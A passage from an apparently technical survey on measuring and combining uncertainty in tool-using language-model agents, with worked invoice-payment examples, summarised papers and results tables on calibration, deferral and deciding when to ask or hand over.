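To account for a tool's errors, the engineer needs to know how often they occur. Suppose the invoice agent needs to check whether a supplier's account is still active, and 80% of similar accounts are. In an audit, the lookup tool returned "active" for 95% of active accounts but also for 20% of inactive ones, because it sometimes reads from a cache, a stored copy that may be out of date.

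If the tool returns "active", Bayes' rule gives the probability that the account really is active:

0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.76/0.80 = 0.95.

The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that the account is active start at 4 to 1. The reply "active" is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely for an active account as for an inactive one, so the odds rise to 19 to 1. A reply of "inactive" would be 16 times as likely for an inactive account, which would reduce the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20.

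Suppose the agent repeats the call and gets "active" again. If the tool read the same cached copy, the second reply was certain to match the first, so the probability remains 0.95. If the agent treats the replies as independent, it will multiply the odds by 4.75 again and get about 90 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. The apparent risk then falls from 5% to about 1%, even though the second reply added no information.

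The error grows with each repeat. In the original invoice example, the agent needed to be about 99.8% sure before paying without asking. If paying into a closed account is as costly as paying the wrong firm, an agent that counts every reply as new evidence will pay after the fourth reply, when the true probability is still 95%.

A second source would justify the higher figure if it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first tool's. The bank's live records might qualify, but another service that reads the same cache would not. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that any number of agents count as one if their votes are perfectly correlated.

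The belief should also weaken with time. If 1% of active accounts close each day and none reopen, the probability that the account is still active falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86 in ten days. A robot's tracker adjusts for this automatically by increasing the variance of its estimate between measurements. A line of text in the context doesn't change, so the agent needs to know when it read the record and how quickly such records go out of date.

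The error rates are estimates too. If the 20% comes from an audit of 100 inactive accounts, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%, which would put the updated probability from 0.97 to 0.93. An error rate measured on accounts from one country or month may also not hold for accounts from others.

### Adding the tool's uncertainty to the model's

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty in a single score. They consider a model that receives a question x, makes a tool call a, gets an output z, and writes an answer y. They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. If the answer depends on the call only through the tool's output, the uncertainty of the answer given the question is

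H(y|x) = H(y|z, x) + [H(z|a) − H(z|y, a)] + [H(a|x) − H(a|x, y)].

The three positive terms measure the uncertainty in the model's final answer, in the tool's output and in the call. The two subtracted terms correct for overlap but are very hard to calculate because they involve all the calls the model could have written.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore use what they call the strong tool approximation. They assume that the tool's output almost determines the answer and that the answer almost reveals the output, so H(z|y, a) is close to zero. They also assume that the question contains everything needed for the call. Knowing the answer then reveals little more about the call, so the two terms in the second pair of brackets cancel out. This leaves

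H(y|z, x) + H(z|a),

the uncertainty of the answer once the model has seen the output, plus the uncertainty of the output.

Suppose a classifier reports a 95% chance that an account is active, and the model always repeats the more likely status. The model's answer on its own has zero entropy, so the model appears certain. Adding the classifier's entropy raises the total to 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

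The tests of the method used three small language models and questions about flowers and diabetes. One question gives a flower's measurements and asks which of two collectors would want it, so the model must get the species from a classifier. For half of the questions, the classifier's output was random. The table again uses AUROC to measure how well each score separated correct from incorrect answers. Answer uncertainty here is entropy over meanings.

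| Model | Flowers: answer only | Flowers: tool only | Flowers: both | Diabetes: answer only | Diabetes: tool only | Diabetes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.615 | 0.806 | 0.845 | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.642 | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.515 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.667 | 0.753 | 0.786 | 0.516 | 0.781 | 0.782 |

The combined score was the best in every case, though most of its improvement over the answer alone came from the tool's uncertainty. Estimating the full formula from a few examples usually gave worse results than the approximation. In a third test, the tool retrieved documents for yes-or-no questions. The combined score did better than either part for all three models, but only slightly for two of them. For Mistral, a simpler score based on the answer's token probabilities did better than the combined score. The assumptions were less accurate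 in this test because the model sometimes already knew the answer or had to reason further from the document.

The experiments suited the method because the tool made many random errors and its uncertainty was known. Few databases report their uncertainty. A cache that always returns "active" for an account has an output entropy of zero, even if the account closed last month. For such a tool, the engineer has to update the agent's belief using audited error rates, then use the remaining uncertainty in place of the output entropy. If the updated probability is 0.95, the remaining uncertainty is also 0.29 bits.

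The approximation also leaves out uncertainty about which call to make. If the agent isn't sure which of two similarly named firms sent the invoice, it can look up the wrong one even when both remaining terms are close to zero.

### Learning how much each check is worth

A typical agent uses many tools, so auditing them all would take a lot of work. In *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026) instead learn from past runs how strongly different kinds of evidence predict success. Their method needs only a record of each run and whether the task succeeded.

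The evidence includes simple checks, such as whether a call was well formed, whether it ran without an error, and whether a search found any new documents. It also includes a measure of the model's own uncertainty, such as token probabilities or stated confidence. For each item, the method estimates how common the observed result is in successful and failed runs. It then adds the logarithms of these ratios to the prior log-odds of success:

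log-odds of success = log(π/(1 − π)) + Σ log(p(eⱼ | success)/p(eⱼ | failure)),

where π is the usual success rate and eⱼ is the jth piece of evidence. This is the same calculation as in the account example, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds.

Suppose 10% of searches in successful runs find nothing new, compared with 40% in failed runs. An unproductive search then divides the odds of success by four, while a productive one multiplies them by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. An agent that recovers from a failed check can still get a high score.

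Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method in 15 environments, using five language models and eight agent programs. They measured how much the results improved when they rejected the most doubtful runs, up to half of them. On their scale, 0 matches rejecting runs at random and 1 is a perfect ranking. On questions that require several searches, adding the checks to stated confidence raised the score from 0.320 to 0.443. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, adding them to token probabilities raised it from 0.017 to 0.207.

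However, the checks have to be informative. In one set of retrieval tasks, the checks did not record whether a search had found new documents. On their own, they ranked runs slightly worse than chance, and combining them with stated confidence gave a lower score than stated confidence alone.

The basic method had the highest average scores on coding and retrieval. A version that also accounts for the length of the run and treats the last step separately did best on interactive tasks such as customer service and web browsing. This version averaged 0.450 over all 15 environments, compared with 0.424 for logistic regression, a standard way to predict success from the same kind of data. The basic method worked well with only 30 to 50 past runs, while logistic regression typically needed about 200 to come close. The calculations added less than 0.001% to the time for each step, unless the agent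 needed an extra call to state its confidence.

The trained method usually still worked when the model, the agent program or the dataset changed within the same type of task. When Vazhentsev and colleagues transferred it between simulated household tasks and software engineering, its ranking was close to random. With 10 to 15 labelled runs from the new type of task, it again did better than the model's uncertainty alone.

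The formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the run succeeds. If they aren't, it overcounts the evidence, as the agent does when it calls the cache twice. For normally distributed uncertainty scores from K steps, with correlation ρ between every pair, Vazhentsev and colleagues calculate that treating the scores as independent exaggerates their combined log-odds by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, ten scores provide only as much evidence as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. The more elaborate version partly corrects for this by rescaling the evidence from earlier steps.

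These results mainly concern ranking, but the invoice agent needs a probability it can compare with 99.8%. The learned scores were better calibrated than raw token probabilities, and rescaling them on past data improved calibration further. However, the checks mostly test whether a tool ran properly, and a lookup can return a stale record without raising an error. The score will account for stale records only if they are about as common now as they were in the past runs, or if the engineer adds a check that compares the record with another source.

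## How uncertainty combines over the steps of a language-model agent

To pay an invoice, an agent may have to read the document, identify the supplier, look up the account, check the amount and fill in a payment form. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the agent completes 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and 100 steps about 37% of the time. To reach 90% over 100 steps, it would need about 99.9% reliability at each step.

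Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the confidence an agent reports at each step can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance that the whole task will succeed, even if the confidence at every step is calibrated.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated task

Suppose a hidden coin toss decides the outcome of both steps in a two-step task. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that the task succeeds. The actual chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

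The invoice agent is usually closer to the case where both steps succeed together. Suppose all ten of its steps rely on the same supplier record, which is correct 90% of the time, and the agent makes no other mistakes. Then each step is right 90% of the time, and so is the whole task, but multiplying the ten 90% confidences gives 35%.

For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the probability that both succeed is

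p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two 90% steps with a correlation of 0.5 therefore succeed together 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 85.5% of the time, compared with 81% if they were independent. The difference grows over longer runs. If ten 90% steps each have a correlation of 0.5 with the success of everything before them, the task succeeds about 73% of the time, rather than 35%.

Multiplication does give the right answer with conditional probabilities. If q_t is the probability that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded, then

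Pr(task succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

whatever the dependence between steps. In the two-step example, q₁ is 90% and q₂ is 95%, which gives 85.5%. But the agent's stated confidence is not q_t, because the agent may not know whether its earlier steps succeeded. An engineer could estimate q_t from past runs, but the data soon run out. If q_t is always 95%, only 77 of 1,000 runs are still free of errors after 50 steps.

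Dependence of this kind makes the product too low, while overconfidence makes it too high. If an agent states 99% confidence in each of 20 independent steps but is right only 97% of the time, the product is 82% and the true success rate is 54%. These two errors can partly cancel, so a product that looks about right may still come from inaccurate confidence estimates.

Even the exact formula applies only if no later step can repair a failure. Suppose a lookup fails 10% of the time, but the agent always notices and retries once. If the attempts are independent, the agent gets its answer 99% of the time, although the formula counts the first failed lookup as the end of the task.

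Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le that allows for such recoveries by modelling the agent as moving between a few states. Suppose that at each step a working agent has a 20% chance of finishing the task, a 10% chance of getting stuck, and a 70% chance of continuing to work. A stuck agent recovers half the time and otherwise fails for good. If r is a working agent's chance of eventual success, then r = 0.2 + 0.7r + 0.1 × 0.5r, so r is 80%. A stuck agent's chance is half that, or 40%. These estimates are accurate only if the states are well chosen, and the "working" state could include an agent that is confidently using the wrong account number.

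The definition of a successful step also matters. An agent might delete an old supplier record, then need it two steps later. The deletion went as planned but ruined the task. An engineer could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterward. In the version of the coin example that always fails, the first step would then never count as a success. But it is often impossible to tell during a run whether the task can still succeed, which is what the engineer wants to estimate.

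### Weighting steps and tracing inherited uncertainty

Several methods replace the product with another way of combining steps. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, measure the uncertainty of each step from its token probabilities and give more weight to steps where the agent seems to have gone off course. If U_i is the uncertainty of step i and W_i is its weight, the score for N steps is

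√((W₁²U₁² + … + W_N²U_N²)/N).

Squaring makes a single very uncertain step raise the score more. If every step has a weight of 1, ten steps that each have an uncertainty of 0.1 give a score of 0.1. Nine steps with no uncertainty and one with an uncertainty of 1 have the same mean uncertainty but give a score of 0.32.

To set the weights, a small language model measures how far the run has moved from the original question and how well each observation fits the action before it. A hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a series of measurements, then estimates whether the agent is on course, somewhat off course or far off. It learns this from runs that people have labelled.

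The weights helped a lot in some tests and not at all in others. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need multi-step reasoning, they raised the AUROC for Llama 3 70B from 0.629 to 0.783. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.782 without weights and 0.778 with them. Using the measured distances directly as weights, which requires no hand-labelled runs, gave an AUROC of 0.809 in the StrategyQA test, so labelling may not be worth the effort.

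Because the score is an average, it does not rise with the length of the run. An agent with the same uncertainty at every step gets the same score after 10 steps as after 100, even though the longer run is much more likely to contain an error. The score can help rank runs of similar length, but it isn't a probability of failure.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty about a decision into a part that belongs to the decision itself and a part inherited from earlier decisions:

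H(y_t) = H(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) + I(y_t; y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

Here H is entropy, y_t is the decision at step t, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions would reduce uncertainty about this one. Suppose the invoice agent is equally likely to pick either of two firms with similar names, and then copies that firm's account number with complete confidence. The payment step's own uncertainty is zero, but one bit carries over from the choice of firm, and a method that checked only the payment step would miss it.

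Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every path the agent might take. UProp instead samples ten complete runs. At each step of a run, it samples ten possible decisions and continues from one of them. If the alternatives at an earlier step are very different from the decision the run followed, UProp adds more inherited uncertainty to later steps. This assumes that similar decisions have similar consequences. UProp compares decisions as text, so two decisions that differ only by one digit of an account number would look almost the same.

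UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models on a set of Linux tasks, compared with 0.748 for the best method designed for single answers. Omitting inherited uncertainty lowered the AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points. With the default settings, a 20-step task requires about 2,000 sampled decisions and ten complete runs, so UProp needs a simulated environment.

### Graphs, memory and whole-run calibration

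*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents RUPA, which treats an agent's run as a graph. The nodes are events such as user instructions, the agent's actions, tool calls and replies. Links connect the current step to earlier events it may depend on, for example if it repeats an action, extends an earlier line of reasoning or responds to an error message. Each step's score is its own uncertainty plus a weighted average of linked events' scores and a fading average of all earlier scores.

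The weight of a link depends on its type and age. Repetition has a strength of 0.95, feedback about a failure 0.85, and only being the previous event 0.35. The weight falls by 20% for each further step back, so a failed call two steps ago has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, about twice that of an ordinary previous step. These weights are then adjusted for how reliable each type of link is.

Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with other methods on customer service, command-line tasks and general research questions, using six open models. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was about 0.64 for plain entropy, 0.67 for SAUP, 0.66 for UProp and 0.71 for RUPA. SAUP and UProp therefore had only a small advantage over simple signals on these newer models and harder tasks. RUPA's AUROC ranged from 0.577 for GPT-oss-120B to 0.861 for Gemma 4 31B.

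The links seem to carry information. For MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing the graph altogether. But in failed runs, the steps with the highest risk scores were usually repetitive and made little progress, so RUPA may be best at detecting agents that are stuck. A short, orderly run that ends in a payment to the wrong account would show few of these signs.

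In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the language model itself combines the uncertainty from different steps. At each step, the agent records its confidence and an explanation of its doubts in memory, along with the observation and the action. The invoice agent might record that it was only 60% sure which firm had sent the invoice because two firms had similar names, and read this note before paying. If confidence falls below a threshold, the agent uses the explanation to guide several new attempts and chooses among them by a confidence-weighted vote.

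The memory method addresses a problem from the previous section, where an agent saves a guess and later reads it back as a fact. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, alongside a version with the same prompt that discards the confidence after each step. No formula determines how much doubt at one step should lower confidence at later steps. If the agent was wrongly 95% sure of the firm, its memory will pass that 95% on to later steps.

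*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits a model to whole runs instead of combining uncertainty across steps. It turns the token probabilities of a run into 48 features, which, according to *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), cover changes in confidence, the first and last steps, stability and the structure of the run. A logistic regression then converts these features into a probability of success. Unlike SAUP's score, the result is a probability that an engineer can compare with a threshold, but the method needs past runs with known outcomes.

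### Can small errors snowball?

An early mistake could in principle cause larger and larger ones as the agent makes one tool call after another. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, study when this can happen. They rate the distortion of each response from 0 to 1, based on wrong or missing facts and differences in meaning, and add up the ratings over T calls. They assume that responses are stable and that each call's influence on later calls fades quickly enough. The total then exceeds its expected value by more than

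(1 + C)√(2T ln(1/η))

with probability at most η, where C measures how strongly errors carry over from one call to later ones.

The proof tracks the expected final total as each new response arrives. This expectation is a martingale, meaning that its next change is zero on average, so the changes partly cancel. Fading influence limits the size of each change, so the total change typically grows with the square root of T.

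Fan and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with tools that always return the same output for the same input. Distortion grew by about 0.5 per call, and every chain stayed within the bound. However, each call can add at most 1 to the total, so the total could not have grown faster than linearly. The bound is also loose. For ten calls at 95% confidence, it is 5 + 7.7 = 12.7 even if errors don't carry over at all, but the total can't exceed 10. For 60 calls and a C of 1, the bound is about 68, but the total can't exceed 60.

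The assumption that influence fades also needs testing. If influence falls by 30% per call, an error in call 2 should have almost no effect by call 30. But if call 2 returned the wrong account number and call 30 sends the payment, all the money goes to the wrong account. Total distortion would barely increase, since only one fact is wrong. The paper's advice is to return to trusted sources at regular intervals, which would help here if the agent reread the account number from a reliable record just before paying.

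### Measuring calibration along a run

When a decision needs a probability rather than a ranking, the natural quantity to predict is the chance that the whole task will succeed, given what has happened so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) predicts this chance because several actions may be valid at the same step, which makes it hard to say whether a single step was correct.

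Lin and colleagues call such an estimate calibrated at the trajectory level if it is calibrated at each step number separately. For example, 70% of the runs that reach step 10 with an estimate of 70% should go on to succeed. They propose measuring calibration error with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). An engineer records the estimate at chosen points in many runs, notes whether each run finally succeeded, and groups similar estimates together. TC-ECE is the average absolute difference between each group's average estimate and its success rate, with larger groups given more weight.

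A single TC-ECE for all steps can still hide serious errors. Suppose an agent always gives a 60% chance of success. Of 100 estimates made early in a run, 80 come from runs that succeed, but of 100 made late, only 40 do. Overall, 60% of the estimates come from successful runs, so the TC-ECE is zero, even though the agent is underconfident by 20 points early and overconfident by the same amount late. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed difference between confidence and success at each step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that a sequence of confidences can look acceptable on standard measures, including calibration error over trajectories, but be badly scaled for decisions such as whether to hand over to a person.

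### Stated confidence in runs of up to 50 steps

Lin and colleagues had agents estimate at every step their probability of completing the task. They compared these estimates with a baseline, fitted to the outcomes of other runs, that predicted success from only the number of steps taken so far. Two models answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, with at most six steps per question. Two others, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B completed 51% of 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B completed 32% of 416.

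In the table, a positive gap means that the average stated confidence was higher than the success rate.

| Model and task | TC-ECE of stated confidence | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −9.6 points | +28.6 points | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +24.5 points | +60.8 points | – | 0.495 |
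| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −11.7 points | +42.0 points | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +30.1 points | +83.2 points | 0.293 | 0.768 |

All four models were much more overconfident late in their runs than early, although Gemini's late gap is based on only 13 estimates. One reason is that long runs are usually going badly, and the agents didn't lower their estimates enough as a run went on. With Qwen2.5, 77% of the HotpotQA runs that took three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit of six.

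Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number. On HotpotQA, it ranked Gemini's runs better than the step number did, but the difference for Qwen2.5 was too small to be conclusive. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs far better. Llama's stated confidence was worse than chance, so runs with higher stated confidence were more likely to fail.

The comparison favours the baseline on calibration, since it learned from past outcomes and the agents did not. Lin and colleagues therefore adjusted the agents' stated confidences using past outcomes. This reduced Llama's TC-ECE to less than 0.001, but only because nearly every estimate became the average success rate of about 11%, which makes the estimates useless for predicting which runs will fail. The average is this low because failed runs last longer and so contribute more estimates. For Qwen2.5, the adjustment reduced TC-ECE from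 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues also found that agents were too optimistic. Some agents predicted a success rate of 77% but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Estimates made before starting a task separated successes from failures better than a standard review afterward, even though the review had more information.

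Lin and colleagues also used ALFWorld to test the formula for dependent steps. The simulator's planner can calculate how many actions remain, so they could count a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs had no error by then. After 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The product was too low, as the theory predicts for positively correlated steps.

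In the same runs, Qwen3.5's confidence in individual steps was too low throughout, by 22 points early and 31 points late, while its confidence in the whole task became far too high. An engineer who checked only the step confidences would have concluded that the agent was too cautious.

The simulator also showed what happened after a mistake. On average, Qwen3.5's first error came about a third of the way through a run, and Llama's about a fifth. Both models were about 85% confident in their action at that step. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen3.5's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agent using so many steps to undo the error that too few remained to finish the task.

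## When a language-model agent should act, check, ask or hand over

An agent that can accurately estimate its chance of failure still has to decide what to do about it. If the invoice agent suspects it has the wrong account number, it can pay anyway, check another record, ask a person, undo earlier steps, hand the task to a stronger model or stop. The best choice depends on how much each option would improve the result, and if nothing can prevent a failure, getting help only adds to the loss.

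### The value of intervening

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of an intervention i at a point h in a run as

τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h),

where Q is the expected utility of each option, including its costs. An intervention is worthwhile if its advantage is positive, and if several are, the agent should choose the one with the highest. The probability of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues, so it can't determine this difference on its own.

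In the original invoice example, asking was worth 28.3 more than paying at once. Suppose the bank can recover most of a misdirected payment, so a mistake costs 50 instead of 1,000. Paying at 97% confidence is then worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 50 = 8.2, slightly more than asking. The agent now needs to be only 96.7% sure to justify paying without asking, compared with 99.8% before.

A cheap check may be better than either. Suppose looking up a second record costs 0.5, catches nine out of ten wrong account numbers and never flags a correct one. If the agent finds a mismatch, it leaves the invoice unpaid.

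| Action | Value if a mistake costs 1,000 | Value if a mistake costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | −20.3 | 8.2 |
| Check the second record, then pay | 6.2 | 9.05 |
| Ask a person, then pay | 8 | 8 |
| Leave the invoice unpaid | 0 | 0 |

The agent has the same 3% chance of being wrong in each column, but it should ask a person when a mistake costs 1,000 and check the second record when it costs 50. These values also assume that the person knows the right number. If the person only looks at the same out-of-date record as the agent, asking costs 2 and changes nothing. In that case, if a mistake costs 1,000 and there is no second record, asking is worth −22.3, so the agent should leave the invoice unpaid.

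Lin and colleagues make the same point about recoverability: an agent can easily close a file it opened by mistake, but may be unable to take back an email sent to the wrong person. Recoverability can also change during a task. A bank may be able to stop a transfer within the first hour but not after that, so a check is worth most just before the agent loses the chance to undo its action.

### Equal risks that call for different actions

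Measuring the value of an intervention requires knowing what would have happened without it. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents to chosen points in ALFWorld, the simulated household. From each point they tried continuing, handing over to an expert program, and quitting, which was worth 0.

When the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed together across the whole range of predicted chances, so an agent that used a threshold to choose between them would either make many useless handovers or quit many tasks that the expert could have saved.

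Recalibration can't fix this if it keeps the scores in the same order, because a threshold can then only separate the same groups of cases as before. In one test, recalibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average shortfall from the best available option stayed at 0.318. Changing what the predictor learned worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict the utility of handing over instead of the chance of failure, and changed nothing else, the shortfall fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

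They then tested a live system on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. A controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks and had a success rate of 37% across all tasks. One that had learned from the outcomes of the different options handed over 35% and had a success rate of 45%. Handing over every task gave 40%.

The better controller still scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task at the start, on a scale where success scored 1 and failure scored −1. The gains were also smaller in a simulated science laboratory, smaller still on mathematics problems, and too small to be conclusive on HotpotQA. On the last two benchmarks, the intervention was only a second look by the same model.

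An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, calculate the change in the success rate as

pr − (1 − p)d,

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it disrupts. Intervening therefore helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

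A small language model trained to predict failures reached an AUROC of 0.94. Whenever it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, undoing actions based on the same predictor reduced the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%, while another, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70.3%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend trying an intervention on about 50 tasks first. In their pilot on ALFWorld, a small model failed 89% of the time on its own. The intervention rescued 12% of failures and disrupted 56% of successes, so it would help only if the model failed more than 82% of the time. The predicted gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Because so few tasks succeeded in the pilot, its estimate of the disruption rate was rough.

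A predictor may also achieve a high AUROC mostly by recognising hard tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which examines coding agents, recommends also measuring how well the predictor separates good and bad runs at the same task. It further recommends judging an alarm by whether the resulting action, such as a retry, fixes the failure, and allowing the same number of attempts for each option compared.

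### Deferring single steps to a stronger model

A threshold on uncertainty is still attractive because it is easy to add to an existing agent. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies one at every step. A small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the action is above the threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

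Their best measure of uncertainty was perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens it writes. Perplexity worked better when measured on the short text of the action than on the reasoning before it. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 steps as correct or incorrect, and the action's perplexity predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.616 for the reasoning's perplexity.

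Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 practice tasks to set the threshold so that the agent would call the larger model about five times per task. The threshold therefore controls the average number of calls and doesn't limit the chance of a serious error. They calibrated it with the small model acting alone, but the larger model's actions change the situations the small model faces later. This mild policy-induced distribution shift made the actual number of calls differ slightly from the target.

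The table shows results on 400 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-80B as the small model and Qwen3-480B as the larger one.

| Method | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Deferral at random steps | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Deferral at high perplexity | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Larger model alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

Deferring about 15% of steps to the larger model matched its performance for less than a third of the cost. However, random deferral achieved about 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from using the larger model on some steps, regardless of which ones. The 3-point difference between random and perplexity-based deferral is about the size of the statistical error in each figure, but perplexity-based deferral beat random deferral in every combination of models and environments.

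On ALFWorld, the agent often called the larger model late in the run. In failing runs, the small model became more uncertain as it went further off course, so the call may have come too late to prevent much of the damage. A payment agent with the same rule would not call the larger model if it confidently copied an old account number, and the larger model might copy the same number anyway.

### Asking the question that matters most

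The same reasoning applies to questions for the user. The value of information is the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. The agent should ask only if this value is greater than the utility lost by asking.

Suppose the invoice agent is 90% sure which of two similarly named firms sent an invoice. Paying the right firm gains 10 and paying the wrong one loses 50, so paying now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Paying after a correct answer from the user is worth 10. The answer is therefore worth 6, and the agent should ask if asking loses only 2. The agent is much less certain about the date, since it has no idea whether the user wants to pay today or on Friday. But choosing the wrong day loses only 1, so asking about the date is worth just 0.5 and the agent should pick a day itself.

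SAGE, a method by Suri and colleagues, uses this principle to choose between asking a question and making the best available tool call. It represents uncertainty about which tool to call and which values to give it, then estimates how much an answer would help.

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests SAGE with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On When2Call, a benchmark where the agent must answer, call a tool, ask for missing information or admit it can't help, SAGE raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.4%. It also cut the rate of unsupported tool calls from 41.5% to zero.

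On the longer conversations in ToolSandbox, another benchmark, SAGE's overall score was almost the same as the original model's (52.5 compared with 52.9). But the score fell from 90.8 to 71.1 on tasks where the agent lacked necessary information, which is where a method for asking questions should help most. Good results on single decisions may therefore not carry over to whole conversations.

### Training the agent to use its uncertainty

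Zhou and colleagues also trained models to make better decisions about when to use tools. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the decisions, made the models' uncertainty less informative. Before training, the perplexity distributions for correct and incorrect decisions overlapped by 34.5%. After training, they overlapped by 70.2%, because the model had become confident in its wrong decisions too.

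Their method, TRUST, makes part of the reward depend on whether the model is more certain of the right decision than of a wrong one. If m is the average perplexity of wrong decisions minus that of right ones, TRUST multiplies the reward for choosing the right kind of action by

c = 1/(1 + e^(−m/0.1)).

The value of c is 0.5 when right and wrong decisions have the same perplexity, and rises to 0.88 when the wrong ones have a perplexity 0.2 higher. With this reward, the overlap after training was 35.3%, close to where it started.

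| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Original | Ordinary training | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call accuracy | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Unsupported tool calls | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| Direct answers when it should not have answered | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |
| ToolSandbox score | 52.9 | 39.4 | 56.4 |

Ordinary training led to the fewest unsupported tool calls, but only because it made the model reluctant to use tools, and the model's ToolSandbox score fell sharply. TRUST avoided this. Zhou and colleagues tested it only on text benchmarks with two small models and measured uncertainty only by perplexity.

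Training adds no delay when the agent runs, and it can teach the agent distinctions that are hard to write as a rule. But a rule outside the model is easier to change and inspect. If the bank stops recovering misdirected payments, an engineer can raise the threshold for paying from 96.7% to 99.8% the same day. TRUST's reward doesn't include how much harm a particular mistake does, so the trained model would need new examples or instructions to make this change.

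The two approaches also depend on each other, because an outside threshold is useful only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. A sensible design would train the model to keep its uncertainty informative and use a separate rule to weigh the consequences of each choice. The engineer would need to recalibrate the threshold after each round of training, since the same perplexity could correspond to a different chance of error.

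### Measuring where a correction helps

Testing whether uncertainty shows where to intervene requires a much larger experiment, with a correction tried at every step. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) started with 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on tasks from ALFWorld, AppWorld (where agents write code to operate simulated apps) and WebShop (where they buy products in a simulated shop).

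At every step except the last, they inserted a message into the agent's context and let it finish the task. They tried four kinds of message:

- the agent's own reflection on its progress
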